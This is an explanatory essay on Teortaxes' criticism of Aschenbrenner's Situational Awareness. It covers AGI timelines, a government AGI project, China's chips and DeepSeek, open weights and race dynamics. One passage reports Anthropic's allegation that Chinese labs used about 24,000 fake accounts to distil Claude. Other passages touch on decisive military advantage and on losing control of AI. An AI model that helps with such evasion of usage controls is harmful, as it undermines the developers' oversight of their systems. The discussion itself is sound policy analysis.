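# Teortaxes' criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness and its China strategy

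## Who Teortaxes is and what Situational Awareness argues

*Situational Awareness* is a series of essays about artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It describes a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, and then to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must reach superintelligence well ahead of China, and that doing so will require a government-led project. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on X, rejects that strategy. The dispute is about whether a state should run such a project, whether China is the rival Aschenbrenner describes, and how far the AI safety community has joined forces with security hawks. The AI safety community consists of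 the researchers, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risks from AI, many of them tied to the effective altruism movement. Security hawks treat AI mainly as a contest for national power and favour confronting the rival state.

Teortaxes has followed the Chinese AI company DeepSeek since 2023 and is known for championing the company and open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers publish open weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Teortaxes' views are publicly recorded only in short posts on X and in other writers' quotations from them. No 2024 post in which Teortaxes responds to Situational Awareness has been found. The available comments are general, so any point-by-point account of Teortaxes' criticism of the essays is to that extent a reconstruction.

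Aschenbrenner's background is much better documented. He was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend) for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of lecture slides on the essays. He denies leaking secrets, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes him in *The Leopold Model* (2024), a long analysis that Aschenbrenner reviewed in draft. Aschenbrenner published the essays within two months of being fired. Some of the people in Fortune (2025), a profile of Aschenbrenner, thought the essays' packaging and timing were stronger than their originality, while investors credited him with unusual foresight.

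He then invested on the basis of his forecast through a fund, also called Situational Awareness. It started with roughly $225 million and bought into companies that supply the AI boom with data centres, memory chips and electricity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, writes that the fund's assets passed $20 billion, reportedly with about four dollars of exposure for each dollar of capital, before a fall in AI infrastructure stocks in July 2026 wiped out about two-thirds of its value in a month. The loss was a failure of risk management and is weak evidence about whether the essays are right.

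In November 2026, Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter reporting a 65% loss for the quarter and predicting "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). That date is close to the timetable in his 2024 essays. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report for Tencent's technology desk, picks out other forecasts about the speed of AI research, the revenue of the leading labs and the fate of listed companies. These forecasts neither repeat nor withdraw the essays' claims about China and government, so the 2024 text is still the one for critics to address.

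### The argument in seven steps

The essays run to about 165 pages, but the case for the China strategy fits into seven steps. The chapter numbers are Aschenbrenner's.

1. AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" (chapter I). Aschenbrenner extends three trends: growing computing power, more efficient algorithms, and what he calls "unhobbling", the gains that come from removing a model's handicaps, for instance by giving a chatbot the tools to work as an agent. The AGI he has in mind can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level, as Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, puts it.

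2. AGI then takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows (chapter II). Once a model can do a researcher's job, a lab can run a great many copies of it, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on a forum of the effective altruism movement, gives the gap between AGI and vastly superhuman AI as about a year.

3. Whoever leads at that point holds a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to overpower any rival state, nuclear powers included (chapter IIId). Aschenbrenner takes the Gulf War of 1991 as his yardstick. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 dead, against an Iraqi toll he puts at 20,000 to 50,000. If superintelligent researchers squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, then one to three years on the calendar could open a gap of that size, and in a very fast takeoff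 a few months might do. He expects the advantage to reach even nuclear forces, through sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and missile defences built by robot factories.

4. China can compete (chapter IIId). It could build its way into the race, because it adds power plants far faster than the United States and can already make usable AI chips, in spite of export controls, the US rules that restrict its access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. And it could steal the rest. The methods behind a frontier model might fit into an hour's phone call, and with stolen weights China would not have to train its own AGI at all. (Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a further way to catch up and requires neither a break-in nor a copy of the weights.)

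5. The US government takes over by 2027 or 2028 (chapter IV). Aschenbrenner's name for the result is The Project, a government-led effort that absorbs the leading AI companies' work on superintelligence. He expects something like the state's partnership with Boeing more than an outright seizure.

6. A lead of a year or two buys time for alignment (chapters IIIc and IIId). The leader could stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff, or turn much of its computing power over to safety research, and still come first. With a lead of two months, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety", since neither side would dare to pause.

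7. A deal with China is possible only from strength (chapter IIId). Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", and his reason is about stability. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat gained little. If a few months' lead in AI settles everything, a cheat gains the world. He would therefore wait until an American win is plain to everyone, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against proliferation.

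### The trendline, worked once

Step 1 rests on a short calculation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, about 3.16. Aschenbrenner's introduction has computing power for the largest models growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about another half. The two multiply, because an algorithm that needs a third of the computation for the same result is worth as much as three times the hardware. Over the four years from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to 2027 this makes

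$$10^{(0.5+0.5)\times 4} = 10^{4} = 10{,}000.$$

A model of 2027 would then have the equivalent of 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation behind it, with the gains from unhobbling on top.

The arithmetic is fairly robust. In a reaction collected by Mowshowitz, the researcher Davidad redid it with estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put annual growth at 4.1-fold in computing and threefold in algorithms, or 12.3-fold together. He got the second quarter of 2028, while Aschenbrenner's chart has the end of 2027. Davidad's date is later even though his growth rate is above the tenfold in Aschenbrenner's text, so the line on the chart presumably climbs faster than the text's rounded rates. Davidad's own median for AGI was 2031, so he did not rely on the line alone.

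The argument's weak point is how it translates computation into ability. Aschenbrenner says that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, also about four years, took models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and he expects another jump of that size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that nobody knows how far up the chart human-level research lies. Emmett Shear, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, thought the school comparison assumed its conclusion. In his view, GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any high-school student and less fluid intelligence than a preschooler. Both are right about the argument as it stood in 2024, since even a steady trend in computation doesn't show that the ability levels marked on the chart are correct.

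By late 2026 there was better evidence than labels. In 晓静's account, the letter to investors relies on figures from inside the labs. OpenAI's research staff now get about eight working days of labour from AI agents for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The independent evaluator METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Aschenbrenner infers that AI as a whole is advancing at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace, and his firm's model projects that 2027 will bring about as much progress as three years at the 2024 pace. A doubling is well short of an intelligence explosion, but it is the mechanism of step 2 at work, and it weakens the case for rejecting the China strategy on the ground that the technology will stall.

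### Which steps the China strategy needs

The strategy in Situational Awareness depends least on the exact date. Mowshowitz, who examined which of the essays' claims are essential to the argument, thinks it changes little whether AI starts to accelerate its own development in 2027 or 2029. The strategy does need this to happen soon enough for present governments to plan around. If it never happens, AI is an important industry and an ordinary military asset, with no finish line to reach first.

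The argument depends far more on step 3, including the part about nuclear weapons. If nuclear deterrence survived superintelligence, a country that came second would be poorer and weaker but still safe from conquest, as several countries are now. Sam Harsimony, whose reply Mowshowitz discusses, disputed this step, arguing that laggards will catch up quickly, that a few years is too short to build the necessary hardware, and that disarming a nuclear power in time is a pipe dream. Mowshowitz sides with Aschenbrenner but admits that he can't say in detail how the disarming would work. Aschenbrenner only lists candidate technologies, which is thin support for a claim so important to his argument.

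The seven steps rest on a value judgement that a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. Aschenbrenner argues in chapter IIId that past dictatorships had to rely on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A ruler with robotic forces and an AI watching every citizen would not need to rely on them and might never fall. He adds that he doesn't claim to know the right values, and wants a world in which people can still correct mistakes. Readers who reject the judgement, or who think an American government with the same tools would be nearly as dangerous, have no reason to want America to win the race, even if they accept the trendlines.

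Step 4, unusually, can fail in two directions. Aschenbrenner estimates that within a few years American algorithms could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, which is a comfortable lead if nobody steals them. So if China is weaker than he thinks, or can keep up only by theft, better security at the labs might protect most of the lead, and Washington could wait before doing anything more drastic. If China is stronger than he thinks and can keep pace through its own work, the United States can't get the lead of a year or two in step 6, or the position of strength in step 7 that depends on it. The strategy fits a China that is dangerous but beatable, so evidence that Chinese labs are good doesn't automatically support Aschenbrenner's argument, although people often cite it that way.

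Step 6 is similarly conditional, because extra months at the end help only if alignment is hard enough to need them and easy enough to solve with them. Mowshowitz calls this a narrow window. He thinks alignment is harder than Aschenbrenner allows, so a race on these terms "too frequently dooms humanity". He is also less sure about step 7. He puts the chance that no good deal with China exists at only 60%, or 80% counting cases where governments fail to recognise a good deal. By his estimates a race is still more likely than a deal, but the race is not the only option, and the essays' case for accepting its risks depends on there being no other.

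Step 5 is half forecast and half advice. The forecast has not fared well so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which checks the essays' dated predictions against the record, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Slow government action does not refute the advice, since he could reply that Washington is making the mistake he warned of. The advice depends on a separate claim that private companies cannot protect or control this kind of technology, but a state can.

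## The objection to a government AGI project

In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on the government's takeover, Aschenbrenner's main claim is that officials will not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they grasp what it is. He calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also thinks officials would be right to step in. Teortaxes' views count against that second judgment.

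### How The Project would work

Aschenbrenner leaves the project's legal form open, but he thinks a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, perhaps through defence contracts, is more likely than putting researchers on the military payroll. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility for handling classified material. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

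The chain of command would run through the government. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, which was hidden from Congress and even the vice president. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. The government would keep control of military uses. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it went from building bombers to the 707 airliner.

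Aschenbrenner's case for a government project rests mostly on the risks of espionage and a coup. He argues that no company can keep out Chinese intelligence once the weights become its top target, and he thinks this alone is nearly enough to require a government project. He also argues that a chief executive with a private superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He thinks a single project could slow down for safety where competing companies would race, but he is less sure of this and admits that the government might not be competent.

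### Teortaxes' objection

Teortaxes' position is stated most clearly in the account's X profile, which in October 2026 described the race as "not USA vs China but humans and AGIs vs ape power centralization". "Ape" presumably refers to the primate urge to dominate. The phrase puts humans and AGIs on the same side, so the danger is that a few people will gain command of everyone else and either use AGIs as tools or dominate them too. On this view, superintelligence under Washington alone is the same kind of defeat as superintelligence under Beijing alone, and successful alignment could make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system strengthens whoever gives the orders.

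The profile doesn't mention The Project, so the premises below are a reconstruction.

1. Whoever has sole command of superintelligence can overpower everyone else, at home as well as abroad.
2. The Project would give one government that command.
3. The institutions that restrain governments today would not restrain a government with such a tool.
4. Spreading the technology widely, above all through open weights, would be safer.

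Aschenbrenner can hardly deny that superintelligence would give its holder this much power at home, because he argues that it would give a decisive advantage over other countries. But he argues that the existing restraints on government would hold. He writes that American courts, laws and norms have held for centuries, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. He adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody keeps it in check by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. By contrast, he says, the AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

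This is a good reply about the labs, but it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's own warning about dictators whose robotic forces can't refuse an order. An American president with such forces wouldn't depend on willing soldiers either, and Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse orders among his checks. The historical record comes from governments that needed thousands of people to carry out their orders. Courts and Senate confirmation don't depend on reluctant soldiers in the same way, but somebody still has to enforce a ruling against the people who control the machines. The worry that restraints could fail is therefore serious. It may be a reason to design better ones before any project starts, and Aschenbrenner himself complains that almost nobody is working on the chain of command.

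### Would several companies be safer?

Without The Project, Aschenbrenner forecasts two or three leading companies. They would compete with one another, and the government would hold legal and military power over them. The Project would concentrate power further by merging the companies and putting the AI under the same command as the armed forces.

However, the divisions might not last without The Project. If one company automates its research a few months before the others, it gets the decisive advantage under a chief executive nobody elected. Aschenbrenner adds that if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, the government would of course step in. If he is right, the choice is between a project with a couple of years' preparation and one that officials improvise in a crisis.

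Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Leopold Model*, puts the chance of some form of soft nationalisation at about 70% if the essays' timeline is roughly right, but he doubts that it would put the state in charge. He thinks Boeing, the essays' own example, has decayed in ways that a real arm of the government would never have got away with. A Project like Boeing could leave executives running a state-protected monopoly, which ought to worry Aschenbrenner as much as Teortaxes.

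Whether more holders of the technology make the world safer depends on whether they can stop one another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder has an independent 10% chance of trying to seize power. With a single project the risk is 10%. With three companies, if anyone who tries succeeds, it is

$$1-(1-0.1)^3 = 27.1\%.$$

If an attempt succeeds only when all three make it together, the risk is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in the reconstructed argument. The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence overpowers everyone, but the truer that is, the less any rival could do to stop the first holder who tried. Spreading the technology helps only if the holders' capabilities stay roughly equal and defence works reasonably well.

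### Open weights as a counterweight

Open weights are one way to keep the holders level, though applying Teortaxes' support for them to The Project is again part of the reconstruction. Aschenbrenner answers the idea in a footnote. If American labs published everything, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would get superintelligence free and could build more computing power to run it, while rogue states and terrorists would get new weapons of mass destruction. He also expects open models to matter less over time, since clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the best algorithms are now secret. He does see a lasting use for open models a couple of years behind the frontier. (In late 2026 the best of them, which were Chinese, trailed by months.)

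The cost of computing is the biggest problem for the counterweight. The chips people have determine how many copies of a model they can run and how fast. A government with millions of chips could be far more powerful than a university with a few hundred, even if both had the same model.

Open weights do protect access. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asks why anyone in the world would let a single American company or government control their relationship to such a powerful technology. A hospital or small country with its own copy doesn't have to accept that control. Such access is worth having even if it does little to restrain a superpower. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, defends openness on different grounds. It points out that open-source software runs most of the internet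 and that the US military relies on it, and its concern is keeping America ahead in the contest that Teortaxes' profile dismisses.

Open weights also help malicious users. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander is fairly calm about hacking. He thinks criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but that the public would panic and the government would ban open-weights AI long before the internet collapsed. He is more afraid of bioterrorism, though he is reassured that most bioterrorists are very bad at it.

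Neither point should reassure anyone who wants open weights as a check on the state. If Alexander is right about hacking, the state can end new releases whenever the public is frightened enough, even if it can't recall existing copies. And a capable model could fix incompetence. A terrorist may need only a few chips to get good advice from a model, while citizens who want to balance a government need computing power on something like the government's scale, so open weights would probably help small attackers before they restrained a large state.

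### Who could steal the weights

Teortaxes and Aschenbrenner seem to agree about espionage. In a post on X from about 1 September 2026, Teortaxes says that the CCP can most likely steal AGI weights, and adds that "it wouldn't take CCP". This implies that less capable thieves could also succeed, whereas Aschenbrenner's essays usually emphasize Chinese intelligence. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, judge that the CCP has almost certainly penetrated the labs already. Insiders can also steal secrets without a break-in. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips.

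People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government must lock the labs down, which assumes that a lockdown would work. Soviet spies stole the bomb design from the Manhattan Project despite its military guards. A commenter on Mowshowitz's analysis doubted that an AI version could even begin in secret, because China would notice if the best-known researchers all disappeared to New Mexico. If theft can't be stopped, the United States can't keep the lead that is supposed to give it time for alignment, and The Project loses much of its purpose. Someone who already favors open weights could take Teortaxes' remark as a reason to stop relying on secrecy, though Teortaxes recommends neither course in it.

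Even people who fear concentrated power have some reason to support better security. A thief can keep stolen weights secret and use them alone, whereas published weights are available to everyone. If the CCP isn't the only capable thief, ordinary precautions against criminals and disloyal staff are useful even if they wouldn't stop a determined state.

Mowshowitz was 95% sure that the government must insist on better security and 85% sure that it must assist, but he wasn't convinced that labs were incapable of defending themselves if they wanted to badly enough. Officials could set standards, help with vetting and guard data centres without merging the companies. Aschenbrenner's argument from espionage strongly supports that arrangement, but its support for a single chain of command is much weaker.

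### What governments have done since 2024

The idea reached Washington quickly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in a comment under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, notes that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommend racing to build it. He found nothing in the report to support a commissioner's statement to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

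In April 2025, Harris and Harris published a study of how such a project might work, including its ownership, funding and defences. They devote nearly thirty pages to security and controlling AI systems, and five to the chain of command. That is understandable in a report about espionage, but it means the question behind Teortaxes' objection gets the least attention.

No such project has followed. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not started a project using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets it direct private industry. The leading labs are still separate companies as of December 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so it hasn't failed yet. Several senators have proposed bills that would have agencies study "potential nationalization".

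Some early readers doubted the forecast itself. Leicht, in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, thought it implausible that the government would respond decisively at the right moment, and expected labs to adapt once they had read predictions like these. David Manheim, in another comment on Mowshowitz's analysis, found it strange that a government would be alert enough to nationalise the labs but miss the danger of losing control of the AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts many of Aschenbrenner's premises but denies that a Manhattan Project follows from them. One commenter there replied that the state would become involved gradually, through export controls, security rules and a former head of the National Security Agency on a lab's board. Events so far have been closer to the commenter's version.

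### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most forceful example of state pressure on a lab is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, although lawyers could dispute whether it allows him to commandeer software. The alternative was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. In *AI #157*, written while the threat was pending, Mowshowitz thought either option would badly damage national security and might endanger the republic.

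The Pentagon chose the designation. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", The Next Web, October 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals decision still stood in mid-November, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", an account of both rulings by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

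Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, by a columnist engaged to an Anthropic employee, treats the dispute as what AI safety researchers had long feared, a government that wants AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. The case supports the worry about a single chain of command. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse in public and judges could hear both sides. Inside The Project, the same refusal would be insubordination at a classified site, and the public might never learn of it.

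Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that elected governments should control the military, and that he warned about companies having a veto over how the armed forces use their most important weapon. He could also cite the California ruling as a constitutional check that worked, though it worked only in part because a different court let the other designation stand.

The case complicates the argument for open weights. If Claude's weights had been public, the Pentagon couldn't have cut anyone off from the model by punishing Anthropic, and contractors could have kept running their own copies. But the Pentagon could also have run its own copy for surveillance or weapons without asking Anthropic.

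## The objection to treating China as a rival to outrace

Aschenbrenner accepts the dangers of a government project because he thinks the alternative is a race that America might lose to China. The China chapter of Situational Awareness makes four claims: the Chinese state will race for superintelligence and could use it to dominate others; China can build enough computing power to compete; it will steal the algorithms it lacks, and perhaps the weights; and the world is safer if America pulls well ahead than if it holds back.

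Teortaxes' known statements cover only some of this. In the profile text of October 2026, Teortaxes rejects the idea that the contest is between countries but gives no view on what Beijing wants. In a September 2026 post, Teortaxes agrees with Aschenbrenner that China could most likely steal AGI weights. No known dated post by Teortaxes discusses China's computing power or whether American talk of a race provokes one, so the arguments on those points come from other people.

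### What China wants

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and he expected soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar data centres to wake it. He didn't claim that China was already racing. He admitted that he didn't know the party's aims and pointed instead to its record, including the million Uyghurs it put in camps, the crushing of a free Hong Kong and its designs on Taiwan. He argued that superintelligence would tempt any ruler, and he saw little in this record to suggest restraint.

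Chinese officials and founders don't all want the same thing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers who compete in different ways from American labs, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy focus. Policymakers have prioritised practical uses, and Chinese companies have built DeepSeek's models into products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a research strategy aimed at AGI in an interview published in China in July 2024. DeepSeek, which Teortaxes champions, is therefore one of the clearest examples of a Chinese organisation trying to build AGI. Liang's ambition doesn't mean the state seeks world domination, but the state could probably take over a Chinese lab more easily than the Pentagon could force Anthropic to comply.

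Official priorities are weak evidence anyway, because a government that understood the stakes might keep quiet about it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Leopold Model* that he would consider doing so in Beijing's place, so he was only 80% sure in 2024 that neither government had understood them. The subject is no longer obscure in either capital. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is, and note that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue a dialogue on AI in Shenzhen that November. The White House calls the topic "superintelligence". Talks are not a treaty, so they don't refute Aschenbrenner's view that a deal has to wait for a clear American lead, but they do show that a government can understand the stakes and negotiate as well as compete.

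Predictions about what the party would do after winning are harder to test. One commenter on Mowshowitz's analysis argued that camps, censorship and surveillance are ways of keeping power, and that a party with superintelligence would no longer need them. Another replied that the people who run a dictatorship want status and control for their own sake. The reply is more convincing, since a secure ruler may still enjoy ruling. But the second commenter thought much the same of American officials, "if perhaps to a lesser extent". That view is closer to Teortaxes' complaint about centralised power than to Aschenbrenner's case for an American victory.

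### How far behind China is

Aschenbrenner thought chips would not stop China. Its factories could make them at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, which he considered good enough. By his figures, it took about three of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, at $17,000 each, to match one Nvidia H100 at $20,000 to $25,000, so China was paying two to three times as much for the same computing.

He expected China to bear the extra cost easily. Making a chip costs less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for it, and chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. Chip manufacturing is therefore at most 12% of the total cost, so trebling it would add at most 24%. The real limit would be electricity, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

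This calculation is about price, but China's main problem has turned out to be making enough chips. Aschenbrenner did call the number China could make "a critical open question". In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. China has abundant energy, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

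Seven per cent means a gap of about 14 times. At the growth rate in Aschenbrenner's introduction, half an order of magnitude a year, that corresponds to

$$\frac{\log_{10}(1/0.07)}{0.5} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}.$$

This is only a rough conversion, because it compares two sites rather than two countries, and a lab can use more than one site.

The gap between Chinese and American AI models is smaller than the gap between the two countries' data centres. In 2024 the commentator Ate-a-Pi, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put China 15 months behind. By July 2026 Chow (2026) was reporting in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances had put more pressure on American companies. China's outlook had worsened by late November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might slip to as much as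 nine months behind. He blamed export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

If AI is advancing at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace, as Aschenbrenner says in his letter to investors, a nine-month lag now covers as much progress as 13 to 18 months did in 2024. The lag can therefore get shorter without the gap in ability narrowing.

Export controls haven't stopped Chinese labs from running their models in China. DeepSeek's models, for instance, can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. But this is weak evidence that DeepSeek could train at the frontier without Nvidia, because training a new model, unlike answering users' requests, requires a great many chips working closely together.

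On hardware, then, China is a weaker rival than Aschenbrenner feared. If a chip shortage is holding China back, export controls are already achieving part of what he wanted from The Project, with much less danger to American institutions. That depends on Washington keeping the controls, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists looser controls as one way policy had departed from his expectations by May 2026.

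### Research, copying and theft

In 2024, Aschenbrenner had a low opinion of Chinese research. He wrote that Chinese models were often "mere ripoffs" of American open releases, and gave the example of Yi-34B, which closely followed the design of Meta's Llama 2. He didn't think China had produced any of the key recent breakthroughs.

DeepSeek already fit this description poorly when the essays came out. It had released *DeepSeek-V2* a month earlier, in May 2024. V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each piece of text and is therefore cheaper to train and run. *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, an index of work by and about the company on the writer Gwern's website, lists technical papers from *DeepSeek LLM* and *DeepSeek-V2* in 2024 to *DeepSeek-V3.2* in 2025, and a preview of V4 in 2026.

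The January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 matters more to the dispute. It explains how to train a model to reason through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and kept the method secret. DeepSeek built a similar model and published both the method and the weights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

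R1 weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy, which assumes that America will keep its lead in algorithms as long as nobody steals them. A competent rival who knows that something is possible may need only months to work out how to do it. DeepSeek hasn't kept up that pace with every release, though. In 2025 The Information reported that the launch of DeepSeek's next reasoning model had stalled because Liang was unhappy with its progress.

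Anthropic's allegations suggest the opposite. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million conversations with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts to train their own models. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax held about 13 million of the conversations and DeepSeek only about 150,000, or roughly 1% of the total.

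The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since DeepSeek could have both done original research and copied Claude. DeepSeek's papers and weights let outsiders test its methods and run its models, but they don't reveal everything the company trained on. Anthropic's figures, if it has attributed the accounts correctly, show an organised effort to copy Claude. They don't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from that copying, and Anthropic is a competitor whose logs nobody else can inspect. The crackdown Ahmed describes may help show how much the copying mattered, since labs that depended on it should now fall behind, but the chip shortage could also set them back, which will make the cause hard to identify.

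Distillation differs from the theft Aschenbrenner had in mind, which would let a lab catch up immediately by taking the best model's weights. A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers needs that model to exist first, so it can follow closely but will struggle to overtake by copying alone. American progress therefore helps Chinese labs improve too, which limits the lead the US can gain by racing. Checking who is using a model would be an easier remedy than merging the companies that make it.

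Forecasts about open models have done badly. Aschenbrenner expected them to end up a couple of years behind, and in 2024 Mowshowitz thought it 70% likely that they would fall further behind closed models. A commenter under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* says people wrongly thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, then were surprised that it was open rather than a secretive Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner did take Chinese AI seriously, but he didn't expect it to be open.

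DeepSeek's openness is the best evidence for Teortaxes' side, because a state set on a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its leading labs give their work away. Beijing could still forbid such releases once it thought the models valuable enough. Chinese models also carry the party's censorship, the subject of several studies in the index. But outsiders can at least examine and retrain a published model, which they can't do with a closed one.

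### Does talk of a race start one?

Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) argues that the essays help produce the danger they describe. Aschenbrenner presents the race as a fact, but Futerman thinks officials who accept the description of AI as a matter of American national security will act in ways that make it true. He would rather governments treat advanced AI as a threat to all of humanity, which would give rivals a reason to work together.

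Richard Hanania worries more narrowly, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, that the larger programme could prompt China to start racing, though he calls better security at the labs low-hanging fruit. Futerman, by contrast, is concerned with how Americans define the problem. Neither argument is Teortaxes' own. A quiet American lead might satisfy Hanania, but it would still concentrate power in the way condemned in Teortaxes' profile.

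Mowshowitz makes a similar point using decision theory. A side that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed will conclude that racing is the only sensible move. The rival may be reasoning the same way, so each side should ask whether its own reasoning is causing the race. Mowshowitz considers this the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including the decision to publish. Sam Harsimony adds that a competent CCP will read the essays.

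The charge is only partly convincing as history. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea that America must reach AGI before China to policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Washington had already restricted chip exports by then, and one of Mowshowitz's commenters dates American hostility toward China to about 2010. The essays told an existing story vividly and brought it to a larger audience. The sums that American companies are spending on AI would have caught Beijing's attention without them.

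The argument is stronger against The Project. Merging the American labs under government command, with the stated aim of military dominance, would be impossible to hide and easy to interpret as a threat. It would give Beijing, whatever its earlier intentions, a good reason to do what Aschenbrenner fears.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what happens after one side wins. He finds it plausible that America would reach AGI a year or two before China, partly because only America is racing. But he wants supporters of the race to explain what good this does if the winner then stands by while everyone else catches up. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to impose rules against proliferation. That works only if China accepts the deal he proposes or America is willing to force it to, and his chapter describes the deal's benefits in much more detail than what happens if China refuses.

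### What a large lead is for

Aschenbrenner rejected the reading that he wants to win at any cost when Mowshowitz put it to him, though the essays can easily give that impression. Mowshowitz then reconstructed the thesis as he understood it: a close race between nations or labs almost certainly ends badly, at least a soft nationalisation is the only way to avoid one, and the point of a large lead is to leave room for caution.

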